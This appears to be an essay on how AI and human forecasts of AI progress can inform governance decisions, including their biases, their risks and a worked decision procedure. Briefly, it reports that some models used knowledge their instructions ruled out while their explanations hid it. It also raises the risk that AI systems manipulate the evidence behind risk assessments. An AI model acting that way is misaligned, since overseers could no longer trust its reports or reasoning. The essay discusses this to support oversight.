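Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the longest task that AI systems can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. At those ratios, a system that handles 12-hour tasks on a benchmark would manage tasks of only about 20 minutes in a company's everyday research. A forecast that is right about the benchmark can therefore mislead someone who cares about everyday work.

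Superforecasters were already too cautious about AI in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with those of the research group Epoch. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest AI training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch used 34% to 91%. Over five years, spending would multiply by 1.7 at 11% a year and by 4.3 at 34%. The tournament's experts expected growth of 6% to 20% a year, which was little better than the superforecasters' forecast.

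The choice of panel can matter as much as the method. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023), an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, points out that Samotsvety expected far more technological change from AI than the forecasters in the institute's survey on existential risk did. The forecasters in both groups had good short-term records.

AI governance depends on forecasts of both AI capabilities and the politics around them, but people who forecast capabilities well may do badly on the politics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a well-known set of predictions from 2021 about AI in 2026. The technical predictions mostly held up, but the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not.

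### Do AI systems forecast AI any better?

An AI system that matches superforecasters on elections and share prices may also repeat their mistakes about AI. A bot that searches the web will find forecasts by the same people who were too cautious, and many bots have instructions to favour the status quo. A model whose training data ended a year ago may also start from an outdated picture of what AI can do, unless its search corrects it.

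The few published results give little reassurance. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year at 5%, and it happened in September. Events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance still happen one time in 20, so one miss proves little. But this miss underestimated AI progress, as the human errors did.

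Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), two of whom work at the company NLPQuant AI, ran the most direct test in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the name of an AI system, some public facts about it and a few sample questions from a benchmark, and asked how accurate the system would be on it. On seven benchmarks that already existed when Claude's training data ended, its estimates explained 50% to 89% of the differences between systems. On eight benchmarks released later, when it had no sample questions, its estimates ranked the systems little better than their release dates did.

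The later benchmarks are the better guide to how Claude would do on new capabilities, since its training data can't include their results. Its forecasts on those benchmarks reflected little more than the expectation that newer systems are better, which anyone could guess. The test is still limited evidence about forecasting systems, which can search for news and run several models.

The estimates still helped. In trial runs for a NeurIPS competition, they lowered the Brier score on hidden benchmarks from 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, to about 0.20 before the evaluators had graded any answers. Shan and colleagues found that an estimate was about as useful as four to eight graded answers. That would save little when grading is cheap, and testing a system will usually be better than asking a model to predict the result.

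### The case for using AI forecasts

The strongest argument for AI forecasts is that most governance decisions get no explicit forecast. An official deciding whether to hire inspectors or fund a test laboratory relies on advisers whose predictions nobody has written down or scored. An AI forecaster with a public track record would improve on that even if it were somewhat less accurate than a superforecaster.

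AI forecasts are also much cheaper and faster than human ones. Astral Codex Ten describes a forecast by FutureSearch's system on whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. The system estimated a 7% chance, competitor Preseen's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. A human team might charge tens of thousands of dollars for such a question and take weeks. At $8 a forecast, an agency could follow 100 indicators every week for a year for $41,600, about what a human team might charge for one or two questions.

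Because the forecasts are so cheap, they don't have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose five of the 100 indicators are about to go wrong, and the system flags four of them and ten of the others. Only four of the 14 alarms are right, but the staff can investigate 14 indicators instead of 100 and miss only one problem.

An AI system can also be asked any question, whereas prediction markets carry few questions about obscure regulations, and traders sometimes exploit a market's badly worded rules. To find out which assumption matters most, an analyst can change one and ask the AI system again, dozens of times if necessary, which few human panels would tolerate.

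Forecasts can also influence people outside the organisation that asked for them. *The near term potential of AI forecasting* argues that public forecasts are hard to ignore, even for people who dislike them, but only if their quality is obvious. By the essay's standard, the reasoning would have to convince people who have staked their careers or identities on the opposite view. A good score on a general benchmark is unlikely to convince them to trust a forecast about AI.

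### Which uses the evidence supports

The best-supported use of AI forecasts is monitoring things that people can check within a few months, such as whether a company will publish its risk report on time or a state legislature will pass a particular bill. Bots have nearly tied with the Metaculus professionals on similar questions. Users can also measure the forecaster's record on the relevant subject. If a system assigns a 20% chance to events that really have a 40% chance, an analyst would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the bias after about 35 independent questions.

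Questions about AI are rarely independent. One new model can raise the scores on a dozen benchmarks at once. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.3, then 35 questions give about as much information as three independent ones (35 ÷ (1 + 34 × 0.3) = 3.1). An agency should therefore spread its test questions over different subjects and dates.

There is much less evidence for using AI forecasts to compare policies. AI systems have done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the newest systems have no published results on them. Even a good forecast of an outcome may not show how much an action would change its probability. Astral Codex Ten asked two systems for the chance of a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. People campaigning for such a treaty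 need to know how much their campaign would raise that chance. If spending $10 million raised it from 1% to 1.5%, the campaign would be worthwhile for anyone who valued the treaty at more than $2 billion.

Alexander, who supports the treaty campaign, did not accept these forecasts, judging the question too unlike those on which the systems have a good record. That view is reasonable, but it is easy to adopt after seeing an unwelcome forecast. Users can guard against this bias by deciding beforehand which forecasts would change their plans.

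A track record is almost no help in judging forecasts of rare and severe harms, because a forecaster who always says 0% will usually look best until the disaster happens. A company that sets a safety threshold for weapons risks can use AI forecasts for the more frequent steps that lead to a disaster, such as whether the next model will pass a laboratory troubleshooting test, but it should not treat a forecast of 0.1% for the disaster itself as a measurement.

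Long-range timelines have the worst record. The 2054 estimate for a Millennium-level problem was 28 years too late, even though researchers made it less than two years before the event. Policymakers can avoid depending on a date by agreeing in advance what they will do if a given capability appears. Forecasts are still useful for deciding which years-long preparations to start now.

For all four uses, a high forecast of AI capabilities is a better reason to add a safeguard than a low forecast is to remove one, because such forecasts have more often been too low than too high. Removing a safeguard should also require direct tests of the models in question.

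### Risks when the forecast matters

Forecasts about AI can affect billions of dollars and the balance of power between countries, so some people will have reason to manipulate them, whereas few would bother to manipulate a forecast about a film's box office. Except where a study or document is named, the risks below are inferred from how these systems work, not shown by experiments.

A company has a stake in any forecast that could lead to restrictions on it, and its incentives may conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a business plan that depends on AI improving AI, without which Anthropic claims it would lose to its rivals. Investors may like to hear that such progress is close, but announcing it also brings costly safety commitments and political attention. An outsider can't tell which incentive is stronger, so it is not safe to assume that the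 company's forecasts always err in the same direction.

A company can get the forecast it wants without falsifying anything. Suppose it commissions five honest forecasts that average 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If it publishes only the lowest, that figure will be about 8% on average. It could also influence the forecast by choosing the wording of the question or which internal data the forecaster sees.

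Commissioning an independent vendor only partly solves the problem, because most vendors build on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. A forecast about Anthropic may therefore come from Claude. That forecast could be biased even if nobody intended it, because some of what a model is trained on about its developer is material the developer chose. Anthropic's policy covers a more serious version of this risk, recommending that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, assessors consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. One simple check for bias is to replace the company's name with a rival's and see whether the forecast changes. Another is to repeat the forecast with models from several developers.

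Independent reviewers help too. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, and Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's November review. METR was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, which makes the arrangement more trustworthy. The same questions about payment, access and redaction apply to companies that sell forecasts, whether made by AI, as at Preseen, or by people, as at Good Judgment.

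Forecasting systems read whatever they find on the web, and the best ones search obscure documents. Someone who wanted a lower forecast of a dangerous capability could therefore publish a false technical report, or many articles that all cite one. Averaging ten runs wouldn't help if all ten read the same page. Many systems also follow prediction market prices closely, so the same person could try to move the price in a thinly traded market. A few thousand dollars might be enough, and several supposedly independent forecasts would then move with the price.

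The user can check for such tampering by saving every page the system read and rerunning the forecast with one major source left out each time. If removing one article changes the forecast from 40% to 15%, a person should check that article first.

If several agencies consult the same few models, they may mistake agreement for independent confirmation. Suppose five agencies each get a certain kind of decision wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If all five rely on one forecast, they will all be wrong together 10% of the time. Leading models do make similar errors, so the real rate is probably between these figures. Agencies can reduce the danger by using different vendors and having some analysts work without AI. They should also record which models contributed to each judgement.

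A forecast can prevent the event it predicts. Suppose an AI accident has a 60% chance of happening if nobody warns of it, and every 10 points in the published forecast lead regulators to take precautions that lower that chance by 4 points. If the forecaster publishes p, the real chance becomes 0.6 − 0.4p. A forecaster who ignores the regulators' reaction will publish 60%, which lowers the real chance to 36%. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is about 43%, the solution to p = 0.6 − 0.4p.

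The forecaster who said 60% will look too alarmist, though the warning was useful. Publishing 43% would score better but prompt fewer precautions. Users should therefore ask for two forecasts, one that assumes everyone carries on as planned and one that includes the likely reaction to the forecast. They should also prefer questions about capabilities to questions about harms, since a warning changes what people do with a model more easily than what the model can do. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. If a company reads that a rival will soon automate its research, it may speed up its own.

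**An AI system's explanation of its forecast may not show what produced it.** In the test by Li and colleagues, models used knowledge that their instructions ruled out, and their written explanations didn't show it. A court or parliament that asks why an agency acted would receive a plausible argument that may have had little to do with the forecast. Users can learn more by changing the inputs and recording how the forecast responds. Human experts also rationalise, but others can question them and hold them responsible.

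### A procedure for one decision

Suppose a company's safety policy requires stronger protection for its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once one of its models can complete 12-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The protection takes six months to install. In early January 2027, the company's best model can complete 6-hour tasks at that rate on METR's tests, and the company has to decide whether to start installing the protection.

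It first writes down the question: "Will any model that the company has trained by 30 June 2027 reach at least 12 hours at 80% reliability on METR's tests?" If the question covered only released models, a pause like Anthropic's could make the answer No while a more capable model ran inside the company. The question therefore includes internal models, and the company has to let METR test them. The question also needs a rule for what happens if METR changes its tests or publishes late. Good Judgment argues in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that a forecast is only as good as the question behind it, and that no leaderboard measures the quality of the question. Good Judgment sells question-writing as well as forecasts, but the point is sound. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

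Because benchmark tasks are easier than real ones, the company adds a second question about tasks from its own engineers' daily work. It publishes both questions, with the date, before asking anyone for a forecast.

Next it decides how it will use the answer. Starting now wastes $10 million if no model reaches the threshold by June. Waiting gives the company an expected loss of $50 million if one does. If p is the probability that one does, starting is better when 50p is greater than 10(1 − p), which means p is above about 17%. The harm from stolen weights would fall partly on other people, so an outside reviewer should check the $50 million figure.

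The company then records a base rate. According to Todd's article, METR's 80% estimate for the best models reached 3 hours in April 2026 and seemed on track for about 6 hours by the end of the year, which is one doubling in eight months. If that pace continues, the estimate will be 6 × 2^(6/8) = 10.1 hours by the end of June. If the pace has sped up to a doubling every four months, it will be 17 hours. If such projections are typically wrong by half a doubling, the chance of reaching 12 hours is about 31% at the slower pace and 84% at the faster one. The main uncertainty is therefore whether progress is accelerating, and both probabilities are above 17%.

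It asks three AI vendors for forecasts. Their underlying models come from different developers, and at least one vendor doesn't use the company's own model. The company also hires a human panel of five superforecasters and five AI researchers, since the two groups have made different mistakes about AI. Nobody sees anyone else's forecast before submitting, and the company promises to publish every forecast. Repeating the AI forecasts every week until June would cost about $600 at the price Astral Codex Ten paid.

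Suppose the vendors forecast 22%, 30% and 41%, and the panel's median is 35%. Since every forecast is above 17%, the company doesn't need to decide which to trust. If the vendors had forecast 8%, 15% and 30%, the decision would depend on which one was right. The company would then compare their assumptions, starting with the pace of progress, and rerun the forecasts without the company's name and without each major source in turn. Low forecasts of AI capabilities have often been wrong, so the two low numbers alone would not be a good reason to wait.

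For the public record, the company could copy Bright Line Watch, whose page on threats to US democracy shows forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI vendors side by side. The page dates each forecast and includes the AI systems' explanations. It also keeps questions that have resolved or that Metaculus has annulled, so nobody can quietly drop failed forecasts. It shows the experts' forecasts with and without a correction for their past pessimism, and a company could do the same for known biases about AI if it set the correction in advance. Where details would help rivals or attackers, an outside reviewer could hold the full record until it is safe to publish.

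In July 2027, the company scores every forecast. One result is weak evidence of who forecasts well, so the company also asks the same vendors and panel several dozen other questions during the six months. It uses the scores on those questions when it chooses forecasters for the next decision.

A named person, such as the company's head of security, makes the decision, signs it in January, and writes down the reasons, including any reason for departing from the 17% rule. That person reviews the decision in March, when newer models and 10 more weeks of forecasts are available, and remains accountable for it if the forecasts turn out to be wrong.
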